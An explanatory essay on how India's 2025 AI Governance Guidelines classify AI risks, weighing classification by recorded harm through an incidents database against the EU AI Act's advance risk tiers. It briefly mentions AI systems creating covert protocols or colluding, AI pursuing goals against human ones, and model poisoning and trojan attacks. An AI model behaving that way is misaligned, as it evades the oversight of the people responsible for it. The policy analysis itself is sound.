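# How the India AI Governance Guidelines classify the risks of AI

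## What the Guidelines say about AI risk

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* are a set of policy recommendations on artificial intelligence that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released on 5 November 2025. An expert committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote them. They cover computing infrastructure, training, regulation, liability and institutions as well as risk, and they start from seven principles. One of these, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. The Guidelines name six categories of risk and recommend that India develop its own framework for assessing and classifying AI risks, drawing on evidence of real harm, but they do not include the framework itself.

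### Origin and legal status

In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee of that group wrote a first report, which MeitY published for comment in January 2025. The legal scholar Sriya Sridhar (2025) pointed out in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* that the subcommittee repeatedly described minimising harm as the "core focus" of regulation, yet relied on voluntary commitments that could dilute its proposals. The consultation closed on 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme. It drew more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, companies, universities, think tanks and individuals. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee (the Committee) to review them and write the final text. Ravindran and two other members had already sat on the subcommittee.

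The Guidelines are not legally binding, though a firm that ignores them may well break one of the existing laws that the Committee lists. The Committee judged that existing laws can deal with many of the risks and that India needs no separate AI statute at this stage. At the launch, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, emphasised "using existing legislation wherever possible", in the words of the official announcement, the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The Committee sometimes writes "require" or "mandate", for instance on human oversight in critical infrastructure, but in those places it is asking the government to create a duty.

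### Categories and tiers

Risk categories group risks by kind, such as bias or malicious use, without ranking them by seriousness. Risk tiers group AI systems by level of risk, and a system's tier determines its legal obligations. The European Union's AI Act uses tiers.

A program that screens job applications and one that recommends films can both be biased, so both fall in the same category under the Guidelines. A tiered scheme would probably require testing and documentation for the first and almost nothing for the second. It might also place the screening program in the same tier as software that controls a power grid, although the two fail in quite different ways. A developer can tell from the category roughly what could go wrong, but not what the law requires.

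Sorting AI systems into tiers also requires more information than naming categories of risk. Risk in the usual technical sense combines the probability of a harm with its severity, a definition that *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) takes from a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Assigning a system to a tier requires some judgement about both, which isn't needed to name a category.

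### The six categories

The Committee's list is short, and most entries consist of a label and an example or two.

1. **Malicious uses.** The examples are misinformation spread through deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that pass for real), trojan attacks, the poisoning of models or training data, and adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that someone has altered to make a model err, in critical infrastructure.
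2. **Bias and discrimination.** Someone uses inaccurate data to decide on a person's future employment, and the person loses an opportunity or a livelihood.
3. **Transparency failures.** These stem from a lack of adequate disclosure. The example is a developer who uses personal data to build a system without the individual's consent.
4. **Systemic risks.** Market concentration, geopolitical instability or regulatory change disrupts the AI value chain, the line of firms and resources that runs from data centres through models to applications.
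5. **Loss of control.** This could disrupt public order and safety.
6. **National security.** The examples are AI-assisted disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons.

The Committee attributes the list to "a review of available literature", and the accompanying note cites only one work, the paper by Mohanty and Sahu for the think tank Carnegie India. Amlan Mohanty was also a member of the Committee. The paper has five of the six categories. The sixth, national security, appears only in a separate table of thirteen risks in the paper. The Committee seems to have taken it from that table and made it a category.

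The Committee's version changes some of the entries in Mohanty and Sahu's paper. For Mohanty and Sahu, systemic risk meant mainly that sectors such as finance and healthcare might come to depend on a small number of AI systems, so that one failure could spread widely. The Committee instead describes a risk to the AI supply chain and adds regulatory change to the causes of disruption, which is closer to an industry's concern than to a patient's or a borrower's. In the example of bias, the Committee replaces the paper's unreliable or unrepresentative datasets, which can disadvantage a whole group, with inaccurate data. A wrong entry in one applicant's file can lose that person a job without any group being involved, yet the Committee's own glossary defines bias as a systematic difference in treatment.

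The paper's table also includes job displacement, environmental damage, global inequality and superintelligence, which are not among the Committee's six. Mohanty and Sahu narrowed their own list to the risks most relevant to regulation. They thought that retraining was a better answer to lost jobs and that existential threats might not warrant immediate rules. The Committee gives no reason for its omissions. Mohanty and Sahu also offered their five categories as subjects for detailed study toward a classification framework, which they said India did not yet have.

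The categories overlap considerably. A foreign deepfake campaign during an election fits both the first and the last, and so does an attack on a power grid. The overlap matters little in a list of illustrations, but it would matter if duties or incident counts depended on a case's category.

Loss of control has the least detailed entry, and the Committee's ten-point overview of its approach does not list it among the main risks. The Committee partly makes up for this later by recommending human review at critical decision points, so that a person can override an AI output before it causes harm. It accepts that this cannot work in high-speed algorithmic trading, where no human could react in time, and suggests circuit breakers and automated checks instead.

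### Harms the Committee treats as pressing in India

After the six categories, the Committee names two vulnerable groups, the first of which is children. It is concerned that recommendation engines show children harmful content and exploit their developing brains by putting engagement ahead of well-being. The Committee points to the large number of children in India and their growing use of AI, and suggests that the country could lead in building "techno-legal" protections, which are legal requirements written into the design of the technology. Its supporting notes cite a paper from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and an Australian advisory about chatbots and AI companions, but no Indian data on the point.

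Women are the second group, because sexual deepfakes harm them most. The Committee is more urgent about deepfakes than about anything else. It calls harmful deepfakes a "growing menace", asks for immediate action and recommends an expert committee to develop standards for tracing where content came from. Sinha (2025) argues in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* that deepfakes are the only subject on which the document is specific.

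The Guidelines address discrimination against marginalised communities mainly in their seven principles. Under "Fairness and Equity", the Committee wants developers to design and test systems so that they do not discriminate against anyone, including people from those communities. It does not say which communities it means, and caste appears only in the title of a statute in an annexure. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected to this in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* (2025). The group had warned that automating essential services could reproduce inequalities of caste, gender and region, and it found no obligation to test systems for unequal impact and no guarantee of an offline alternative in welfare delivery. Its example was food rations, which people can already be denied when a biometric match fails. This gap is serious because the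 framework's stated purpose is to fit Indian society.

The most distinctively Indian example appears outside the risk section. The Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act restricts prenatal diagnosis to prevent sex selection, and the Committee wants the government to review it because an AI model that analyses radiology images could also reveal the sex of a foetus. The Committee bases this concern on what the technology can do and what some people in India would use it for, and cites no case in which this has happened.

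### How Annexure 4 pairs harms with statutes

In Annexure 4, the Committee lists seven harms alongside the statutes that may apply. This list is the most concrete support for the claim that existing law covers many AI risks. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, appears twice.

| Harm | Statutes and rules |
|---|---|
| AI-generated sexually explicit video of a child | Information Technology Act, 2000; Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023; Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act, 2012 |
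| Impersonation through deepfakes | Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023; Information Technology Act, 2000 |
| Training on personal data without consent | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023; Information Technology Act, 2000 |
| Misleading advertisements for an AI service | Consumer Protection Act, 2019 |
| Unauthorised use of copyright material in AI-generated content | Copyright Act, 1957 |
| Algorithmic trading that artificially affects the market | Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) Act, 1992; Banking Regulation Act, 1949; guidelines from SEBI and the Reserve Bank of India |
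| Discrimination by AI tools in hiring | Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989; Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016; Code on Wages, 2019; Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019 |

Apart from the row on trading, the list matches one that Mohanty and Sahu published a year earlier. Both lists are illustrative, and they are more convincing for some harms than for others. Impersonation is easy to place under existing law, since Section 66D of the Information Technology Act covers cheating by personation with a computer resource, and a fraudster who clones a voice commits that offence whatever software they use. Discrimination in recruitment is harder to address because a rejected applicant may never learn that a model made the decision, let alone prove discrimination, and the annexure gives neither section numbers nor an explanation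 of how such a claim would proceed.

Consent is also a problem. Mohanty and Sahu cite the example of a hospital that collects health data for a diagnosis and later uses it to train a model without the patient's knowledge. One of their interviewees concluded that consent-based regimes "break down completely in the AI context". The main remedy the annexure lists for this harm is the data protection act, whose implementing rules were not yet in place when the Committee wrote.

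The annexure does not match the six categories either. It has no row for disruption of the AI value chain, loss of control or national security, but it has one for copyright, which is not in any of the categories. However, the Committee never presents the table as proof that the law is complete, and elsewhere it calls for an urgent review of the gaps.

### What the Committee recommends and what it leaves undefined

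The Guidelines recommend that India develop a risk assessment and classification framework that "accounts for its unique social, economic, and cultural context" and for the risks to vulnerable groups. The framework should reflect evidence of real harm, some of it from a proposed national database of AI incidents. The action plan lists the framework as a short-term item, to be developed "with sectoral inputs", but gives no date for "short-term" and makes no single body responsible.

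The Guidelines do not define "risk", and the word is not among the 28 entries in the final glossary. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, had asked for a definition in its comments on the January draft. Its reason was that "risk" can cover both a company losing clients because of an AI system and a person being denied health insurance by a biased one, and these call for very different policies.

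The Guidelines also do not sort AI systems into risk tiers, although they sometimes refer to low-risk and high-risk applications. They say that low-risk applications may need only basic commitments, such as transparency reports and a channel for complaints, while high-risk applications "in sensitive sectors such as health or finance" may need additional safeguards. They define neither term and give no method for scoring a system, no threshold between the levels and no list of systems that belong to either. If a hospital uses one program to read scans and another to book appointments, for example, the Guidelines do not settle whether the booking program is high-risk because it is used in a hospital.

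Other recommendations depend on the same undefined scale. The Committee wants liability to vary with the level of risk, as well as with a firm's function and diligence. It also wants sector-specific rules for "high-risk AI use cases" and regulatory sandboxes in "high-risk domains", where firms could test products under supervision with some legal protection. Until somebody defines the levels, a developer cannot work out which of these would apply. Mohanty and Sahu, whose risk categories the Committee adopted, conceded that "high-risk" has no standard definition but listed what it generally includes: critical infrastructure, lending, credit scoring, insurance, product safety, consumer rights, law enforcement and the courts. The Committee could have started from this list but did not include it.

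The government has since described the Guidelines in stronger terms than their text supports. On 19 December 2025 the minister of state Jitin Prasada told the upper house of Parliament that they rule out the unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, a claim that became the headline of the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). The same statement confirms that the Guidelines introduce no new statutory mechanisms. The Committee advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences, the usual means of restricting deployment, unless they consider them necessary. The minister's claim holds only where older rules already restrict deployment. For example, a lender that scores borrowers with AI has to meet the Reserve Bank's 2022 requirements on transparency and consent, as it did before the Guidelines appeared.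 The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official explainer dated 15 February, repeats the six categories and lists the classification framework among the things that India has yet to develop.

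## The case for classifying risk from recorded harm

The Committee's argument is roughly that nobody yet knows which uses of AI will do the most damage in India. A list of dangerous uses drawn up now would rest largely on guesses, many of them borrowed from richer countries. Rules based on wrong guesses would hold back a technology that could help people whom public services reach badly or not at all. The Committee concludes that India should record the harm AI does and use that record to classify risks. Two of its members, Amlan Mohanty and the lawyer Rahul Matthan, had published much of this argument before MeitY appointed them.

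### Mohanty's proposal

Mohanty set out the method in *Making AI Self-Regulation Work*, an April 2025 paper for the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, which Ravindran heads. He had interviewed more than a dozen experts, who disagreed about how far voluntary measures should reach. Some would limit them to low-risk uses, where mistakes do less damage. Others would extend them to high-risk uses, partly because regulators could watch how firms behave and learn whether binding rules are necessary. Both approaches depend on an agreed way to tell low-risk uses from high-risk ones, and Mohanty's first recommendation was to classify risks.

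Mohanty proposed that policymakers begin by collecting evidence of harm from AI in India, through empirical data, case studies and incident reports, to quantify risk. They would then review existing frameworks, such as those from MIT and the American standards institute NIST, and finally classify AI systems or applications along six kinds of risk. The Committee later adopted the same six categories in the same order, so Mohanty had already added national security to his list before the Committee existed. He meant the categories as dimensions for assessing a system, but the Guidelines only list them.

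Bias is the best reason to use Indian evidence. Mohanty points out that caste, religion and language shape bias in India, and that Indian officials consider global principles insufficient for the country's own risks. A foreign list of AI risks may well include recruitment software, but it will not show whether recruitment models in India score applicants lower for a surname that suggests their caste.

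Experts may also be poor at predicting which harms will occur. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), a discussion paper that the Committee's chair co-wrote, cites research finding that neither developers' nor researchers' concerns match documented incidents. Developers concentrate on technical capabilities and bias, while researchers look more at social, economic and environmental harm. The mismatch doesn't prove that the incident records are accurate, because existing databases draw heavily on news coverage and have gaps.

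Mohanty does not apply his method to every risk. He thought that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would probably need binding rules, although he cites no incident in which AI contributed to one. He thought that superintelligence might not need regulation yet, because the risks were unclear and there was "no tangible evidence of harm". These two judgements are hard to reconcile if recorded harm is the test. They make more sense if a severe enough threat can justify acting before harm is recorded, but then policymakers have to classify at least some risks in advance.

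Mohanty used to lead public policy for Google in India, and he discloses that he consults for organisations that could benefit from the paper's findings. He also reports the objections of civil society groups, many of which regard self-regulation as self-serving and want binding rules alongside it.

### Matthan on what India would forgo

Matthan (2025) made the economic argument in *AI regulation report*, a column for the newspaper Mint that criticised the January draft for relying too heavily on principles from the Global North. He argued that rich countries already function well and use AI to become more efficient, so they can give up some of its benefits when the risk looks too high. India needs AI to reach people whom progress has left out, and he thought this could justify "a more aggressive approach to risk" than rich countries would accept.

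Suppose a program for reading chest X-rays misses one case of disease in ten. Withholding it from a city hospital with radiologists causes some delay, but withholding it from a district with no radiologist may mean that nobody reads the X-rays. A regulator who looks only at the program's errors will overlook that harm.

The argument is much weaker for software that ranks job applicants, who would get a decision with or without AI. It is also more about how much risk to accept than how to measure it. A government could agree with Matthan and still fix risk tiers in advance, but put fewer systems in the top tier. The argument is relevant to recorded harm because a country with a different trade-off can't simply copy another's thresholds. It needs its own figures on both harm and benefit, and the incidents database would supply only those on harm.

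### From existing law to "real and present harm"

The Committee's own argument starts from existing law. If current statutes already deal with many of the harms, waiting for evidence does not leave people unprotected, as long as regulators enforce them. The Committee accepts this condition and asks for "predictable and timely enforcement".

It then argues that heavy compliance requirements would burden firms while the industry is young. Voluntary measures can change more quickly as risks evolve, and they also produce evidence. Firms would publish transparency reports on the risk of harm in India, and those that test products in regulatory sandboxes would publish what they tested and the risks they observed. Regulators could make some of the voluntary measures binding as the industry matures.

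The Committee advises regulators to give priority to "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being", and to choose the least burdensome instrument that achieves the objective.

The claim that India would lose from early rules has the least support. The Committee does not estimate how much India would lose and points to no country where early rules have held back adoption. Matthan's argument explains why such a loss would matter more in India, but not how large it would be. Matthan (2025) later welcomed the Guidelines' "pro-innovation tilt" in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*.

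### Risks with no record of harm

The Committee's advice on priorities covers a threat to life as well as present harm, and giving some risks priority does not mean ignoring the rest. The common summary of the Committee's position, that India puts real harms before hypothetical ones, is therefore only partly right.

The Committee lists loss of control among its six risk categories but cites no case of it. It warns that advanced AI systems might create covert protocols or collaborate in ways that amplify security threats, and it wants monitoring standards and audit trails in response. It also recommends human oversight and circuit breakers, which would help only if firms put them in place before an accident. It recommends horizon scanning and scenario planning to spot future risks and rehearse responses, and it wants the AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to do forecasting.

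The Committee accepts foresight as a reason for safeguards but bases classification on recorded harm. It explains how incident reports would inform the classification framework but describes no similar role for the results of horizon scanning. As the text stands, if scenario planners identified a danger in the software that runs power grids, the government could require a safeguard without changing how the framework ranks that software.

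### How the incidents database would work

The Committee wants the proposed national database to show what types of harm AI causes, how AI contributes, when the harm usually happens and what the main causes are. Companies, public bodies, regulators and individuals could all report to it.

Reports could go first to local databases kept by sectoral regulators or other authorised bodies, which the national database would query for their data. This works only if all the databases share a schema, a fixed set of fields and permitted values. If a banking regulator files a wrongly refused loan under "bias" and a health regulator files a wrongly refused treatment under "error", nobody can count wrongful refusals across the country. A Reserve Bank committee has already recommended tiered incident reporting for AI failures in finance, and that system could become one of the local databases.

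In May 2025, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a standards body under the Department of Telecommunications, released a draft schema and taxonomy of AI incidents in telecommunications and critical digital infrastructure for consultation. The draft is a starting point for a common format, but a school or a welfare office would need fields that suit its own decisions and harms.

Firms would report in confidence and "without the threat of penalties". A company that expects a fine for admitting a fault has good reason to keep quiet. But the Committee also wants regulators to enforce existing law, and it does not say whether they could use a firm's report as evidence against that firm, which the firm's lawyers would probably want to know before it reported anything.

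CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, already requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days, under directions it issued in 2022. The Committee considers these rules to cover AI systems built into cloud platforms, financial technology and critical infrastructure, and it wants to use CERT-In's channels to monitor weaknesses in AI systems across critical sectors. It would also add classified intelligence on AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks to the database. Reporting to the database would be voluntary, so a bank would legally have to report a hacked lending model to CERT-In but could choose whether to report a biased one to the database.

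The last stage is a feedback loop in which analysts would look for patterns in the reports, policymakers would use those patterns to identify emerging risks, and the results would shape the classification framework. The Committee does not say who would run the database, which the January draft had assigned to a technical secretariat. It also does not say how many reports should change a classification, or how serious they should be.

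### What counts as an incident

The Committee uses two definitions of an AI incident. The one in the main text comes from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), which defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses a separate term, AI hazard, for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

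The glossary instead defines an incident as any event in which a system breaks down, gives unintended results or acts erratically, "potentially causing harm or violating legal rights". The word "potentially" means that near misses count. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse notices in time, the case is an incident under the glossary but a hazard under the OECD's definition.

In another respect, the glossary is narrower than the OECD's definition, because it leaves out "use". When a fraudster clones someone's voice to trick their parents out of money, the software does what its user wants, without malfunctioning or behaving unpredictably. The case may therefore not count under the glossary, though the OECD's definition plainly covers it. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, given the Committee's alarm about deepfakes, but it still needs correcting before the counting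 starts. Otherwise, two local databases could follow the same document and record different cases.

### Raju and Ravindran's design

Geetha Raju and Ravindran published their paper in October 2025, a month before the Guidelines, and the Committee cites it. Both documents propose a federated database, in which a national body draws on local ones, but Raju and Ravindran say more about who would run it and who would have to report to it.

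| | The Guidelines | Raju and Ravindran |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Not specified | An ombudsman body with full-time analysts and editors |
| Collection | Reports from organisations, regulators and individuals | Reports, plus automated collection from news, court filings and other databases |
| Duty to report | No new duty | Compulsory for high-risk systems |
| Penalties | No threat of penalties for reporting | Regulators may fine those responsible or decommission a system |
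| CERT-In | Its channels help to monitor weaknesses in AI systems | A partial model for the new body, but its rules are insufficient for AI incidents |

Raju and Ravindran call the ombudsman independent, yet they place the incident management board under the IndiaAI Mission, which also promotes AI. They want to collect incident reports in several ways because any single method misses cases. They surveyed existing databases and found no provision that obliged AI companies to report. They also warn that the OECD's monitor, which uses a language model to sort news stories, is prone to mislabelling them. Their design would let people report in regional languages through a web portal or WhatsApp.

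Compulsory reporting depends on a risk classification that the incident database is partly meant to help produce. The executive recommendations apply compulsory reporting to "high-risk public AI systems", but Raju and Ravindran concede in a note that India has no classification to identify the high-risk ones. They suggest asking regulators in each sector for risk levels, and starting with a closed group of trusted reporters in a field such as health or finance. Both ideas are sensible, but under the first, regulators would classify some systems before the incident record exists.

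An analyst would check each report and assess its severity. The factors include the type of incident, the number of people and AI systems affected, how fast the harm spread and how credible the report is. Raju and Ravindran suggest five grades, from negligible to catastrophic. For physical harm, they define a severe incident as one that kills between 1 and 99 people, and a catastrophic incident as one that kills at least 100. They leave the thresholds for other kinds of harm for later.

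The analyst would also give the report two labels. The first comes from Annexure III, which sorts risks into six groups: discrimination and toxicity, privacy, security, socioeconomic and environmental harms, failures and limitations of AI systems, and global security. The second comes from Annexure IV, which sorts harms into nine groups, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of constitutional rights, and separates tangible harms, which an observer can verify, from intangible ones. Two labels are useful because the same fault can cause very different harms. For example, the same technical fault may bias both a health assistant and a tutor, endangering a patient in one case and holding back a student in the other.

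Raju and Ravindran adapted both taxonomies largely from foreign and international sources and expect Indian incidents to reshape them. Changes will be necessary, since the entry on discrimination names race, religion, language and several other grounds but not caste. The database could hold early warnings of loss of control as well as records of past harm, because the risk taxonomy has an entry for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones and the reporting form accepts near misses.

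### An invented report, from filing to classification

In this invented example, a state welfare department uses a model to find pensioners who have died. The model wrongly matches a widow's record to that of a dead woman with the same name, and the department refuses the widow's next claim.

The widow does not know that the department uses AI, but a volunteer from a local group suspects it and files a report through WhatsApp. Raju and Ravindran's form requires a title, a sector and a region but not the name of the AI system, so the volunteer can complete it without knowing which system was used. The form also asks for images or video if no news outlet has covered the case, so the volunteer photographs the refusal letter. The report does not restore the pension, and the widow also has to complain to the department because the Committee wants grievance systems to be separate from the database.

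An analyst must now find out whether the model caused the refusal. The department holds the logs, and Raju and Ravindran acknowledge that investigators would depend on the deployer for such records. If the department cooperates, the analyst files the risk under "Lack of capability or robustness" and the harm under "Benefits/entitlements loss", which mentions pensions. Severity is harder to judge because the scale has no thresholds for lost income and the loss of one pension looks minor. The closest real case in the paper is an American algorithm that denied elderly patients' insurance claims and overrode their doctors. Raju and Ravindran think that case called for a rapid and mandatory response.

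An editor removes the names of the widow and the department before publication. The department and the sector's regulator receive a note about the incident. If a sector has no regulator, Raju and Ravindran would involve the relevant government department instead, which here is the department that stopped the pension.

Some months later, records from several states in the national database show 240 similar refusals. The board discusses them at its quarterly review and sees a pattern that no single office could have seen. To work out how often the models make this error, the board also needs the total number of decisions, which incident reports do not contain. The error rate would be 0.4% if the models made 60,000 decisions and 12% if they made 2,000, assuming that every error was reported. Raju and Ravindran also propose a register of government AI systems, the Public Sector AI Watch, which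 could supply the number of decisions if departments had to disclose it.

With that figure, the board could recommend that the framework rank automated pension checks as high-risk and require an official to review each case before payments stop. Its drafters would then have to decide whether to include similar software that cuts off food rations, about which nobody has filed a report. If they do, they are classifying that software by the harm it could cause.

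## The case for setting risk levels in advance

The alternative is to rank uses of AI by risk before anyone reports harm from them, as the board in the pension example would have to do with the ration software. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (the Act, 2024) does this for a long list of uses. It sorts AI systems mainly by purpose, and a developer's duties depend on the system's risk level, even if no one has reported harm from it. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (2025) that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

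### How the Act sorts AI systems

Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including manipulating people into seriously harmful decisions, scraping photographs indiscriminately to build face recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils for anything other than medical or safety reasons.

High-risk systems are the tier below the bans, and Article 6 defines them in two ways. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. AI that is a safety component of such a product, or is itself the product, is high-risk if the law requires a third-party assessment of the product. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for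 instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and a developer who relies on it must document the reasons.

Article 50 adds transparency duties, which can apply to both high-risk and ordinary systems. Providers must make clear that a chatbot is a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must normally disclose that it is artificial. The Act places almost no duties on most other software, such as spam filters. For these, the EU relies on voluntary codes, much as India does.

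General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale damage to health, safety, security or rights. (The Committee uses the same phrase for disruption of the AI value chain.) The Act presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Developers can count these operations before the model has harmed anybody, so this level depends less on recorded harm than any other.

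| Level | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | No sale or use | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the bans added in 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Duties before sale and during use | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | Similar duties, combined with product safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems with transparency duties | Disclosure, or marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
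| Other AI systems | Measures to support staff's AI literacy; voluntary codes | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 2 August 2025 |

The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The autonomous weapons in the Committee's sixth category therefore have no risk level in the EU.

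### What follows from a high-risk label

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must identify and reduce its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps logs. The design must also let a person oversee and override the system. The developer then has to show that the system meets these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the developer does this assessment itself, without an outside inspector.

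After the sale, the developer must still monitor how the system performs, and the organisation using it must assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

A company that breaks one of the prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for most other breaches, including breaches of the high-risk duties, is €15 million or 3%. The maximum for giving the authorities misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. For small firms, each maximum is the lower of the two figures.

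The EU postponed the high-risk duties a few days before they were due to take effect in August 2026. The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that the technical standards and national enforcement authorities were not ready on time, and that compliance was a heavier burden than expected. This gives some support to the Committee's worry about early rules, for which the Committee's own text offers none, although a heavy burden on firms does not necessarily mean a loss of useful AI.

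### Why act before there is a record

The best argument for setting risk levels in advance is that some harms are never reported. Suppose a program shortlists 30% of the men who apply for a job and 24% of equally qualified women. If 10,000 women apply, 2,400 are shortlisted, 600 fewer than at the men's rate. The 7,600 women who are turned down all receive the same rejection, and none of them can tell whether she lost a place because of the program. An incidents database might well contain no report from any of them. The developer could find the gap by comparing men's and women's scores before selling the program, and a legal duty would give it a reason to do so.

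More reporting channels would not solve this. A WhatsApp form helps people who know that something went wrong, but the people in this example don't. Others may know and still keep quiet because they depend on the office or employer that uses the system. A classification built only on reports would treat a system whose harms go unreported the same as a harmless one.

Another problem is that harm is recorded only after people have suffered it, and correcting some harms later does little good. By the time analysts see a pattern, a student wrongly rejected by an admissions program may be taking another course, or not studying at all.

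The other advantage is that firms know whether their systems are high-risk. A developer can look up recruitment in Annex III before writing any code, but under the Guidelines has to guess whether it is high-risk. In practice, the EU has been slower to provide this certainty than the design suggests. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026, but they were still a draft when the final text of the Omnibus appeared, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Omnibus also rewrote the definition of a safety component, because developers could not tell from the old one whether their systems qualified. Under the new definition, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

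### Indian arguments for a binding law

Thousands of poor families in the state of Telangana lost subsidised food after a government platform, Samagra Vedika, marked them as ineligible. A widow's family in Hyderabad was among them because the system had wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. Officials accepted the system's results and left the families to prove that they were poor, and no law required anyone to explain or review the decisions. Jeet Pattanaik (2026) uses the case to argue for an Indian AI Act in *From Guidelines to Law*, a September article in the Review of Democracy.

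Pattanaik gives India credit for its data protection act, the Reserve Bank's framework for AI in finance and the rules that made deepfake labelling compulsory in February 2026. But almost all of these measures target platforms and private companies, and much of this regulation rests on rules that one ministry made without a vote in Parliament. A ministry can drop such rules as quickly as it issues them. In March 2024 MeitY told companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models, then withdrew the demand about two weeks later after an industry backlash.

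That episode supports Pattanaik's case for a statute, but it also suggests that advance control can go wrong when officials have not decided what to control. "Unreliable" could describe nearly any language model of the time. With a list of uses like the one in Annex III, companies would at least have known whether the demand applied to them.

Pattanaik wants a law that would borrow the EU's risk-based approach, build on India's digital public infrastructure and hold the state to the same standard as businesses. The EU's rules would address much of the complaint about Telangana. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, so a system like Samagra Vedika would need human oversight, and a family that lost its food benefits could demand an explanation.

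However, the European Union does not hold public bodies fully to the same standard as businesses. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. Under the Omnibus, high-risk systems that public authorities already use when the duties begin have until August 2030 to comply, so a European system like Samagra Vedika could run for years before the Act protected anyone from it.

The Telangana case does not entirely favour setting risk levels in advance. Al Jazeera reported the exclusions in January 2024, so a government that wanted to classify welfare software by its record had evidence of harm. But no rule required it to act on that evidence. A good incidents database with a clear trigger for action might have created such a requirement, though only after thousands of families had gone without benefits.

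Pattanaik also wants India to learn from Europe's stumbles. The EU's explanation for the postponement suggests that standards and a working regulator should be in place before the duties start. India would find this hard. The Guidelines acknowledge limits on regulatory capacity and say that public officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate the AI they buy. A long list of high-risk uses could produce a lot of paperwork that nobody can check. A short list, starting with welfare and other state decisions, seems more realistic.

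The government has moved toward Pattanaik's position, at least in its public statements. In November 2025 the Committee saw no need for a separate AI law. By July 2026 India's IT secretary was telling reporters that "probably the time has come to look ...", as quoted by Pattanaik. It is unclear from the remark whether such a law would contain risk tiers.

### One hiring tool under both systems

Suppose a company in Bengaluru builds a program that ranks job applicants and sells it to a bank in Lyon and another in Mumbai. The company trained the program on the careers of past employees, and it learned to give lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, many of whom are women who took time off to raise children.

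The company has to follow the Act for the sale in Lyon even though it is based in India. Annex III lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and the exemption for minor tasks does not apply because the program profiles people. The company must check the data for bias, and a proper check should reveal the problem with career gaps. Testing for ethnic bias is harder because the company needs to know the applicants' ethnicity. The European Union allows developers to use such sensitive data for this purpose, but only under strict safeguards and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. After its assessment, the company registers the program in an EU database. The bank must tell applicants that it uses the program, and a rejected applicant can ask what part the program played in the decision.

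If the company added a feature that claimed to read candidates' emotions in video interviews, the sale would probably become illegal, because the ban on emotion recognition at work would likely cover recruitment.

The Guidelines put the program under bias and discrimination but impose no duty before the sale in Mumbai. The company may publish a transparency report, certify its own program or pay for an audit, and the Committee suggests rewarding firms that do so, for example with government endorsement or access to regulatory sandboxes. The Committee also wants developers to have standard datasets for testing fairness in Indian conditions, which would make it much easier to check for caste bias.

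If hiring software discriminates, the equality statutes in Annexure 4 may apply, though a rejected applicant will find them hard to use. The harm enters the evidence base only if somebody reports it. Enough reports might eventually lead India to classify hiring software as high-risk, as the EU did from the start.

The contrast is much weaker today than this account suggests. The National Law Review reports that the EU postponed the duties for several kinds of AI system, including those used in employment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a job applicant in Lyon depends on general equality and data protection law, and is in a position not so different from that of an applicant in Mumbai.

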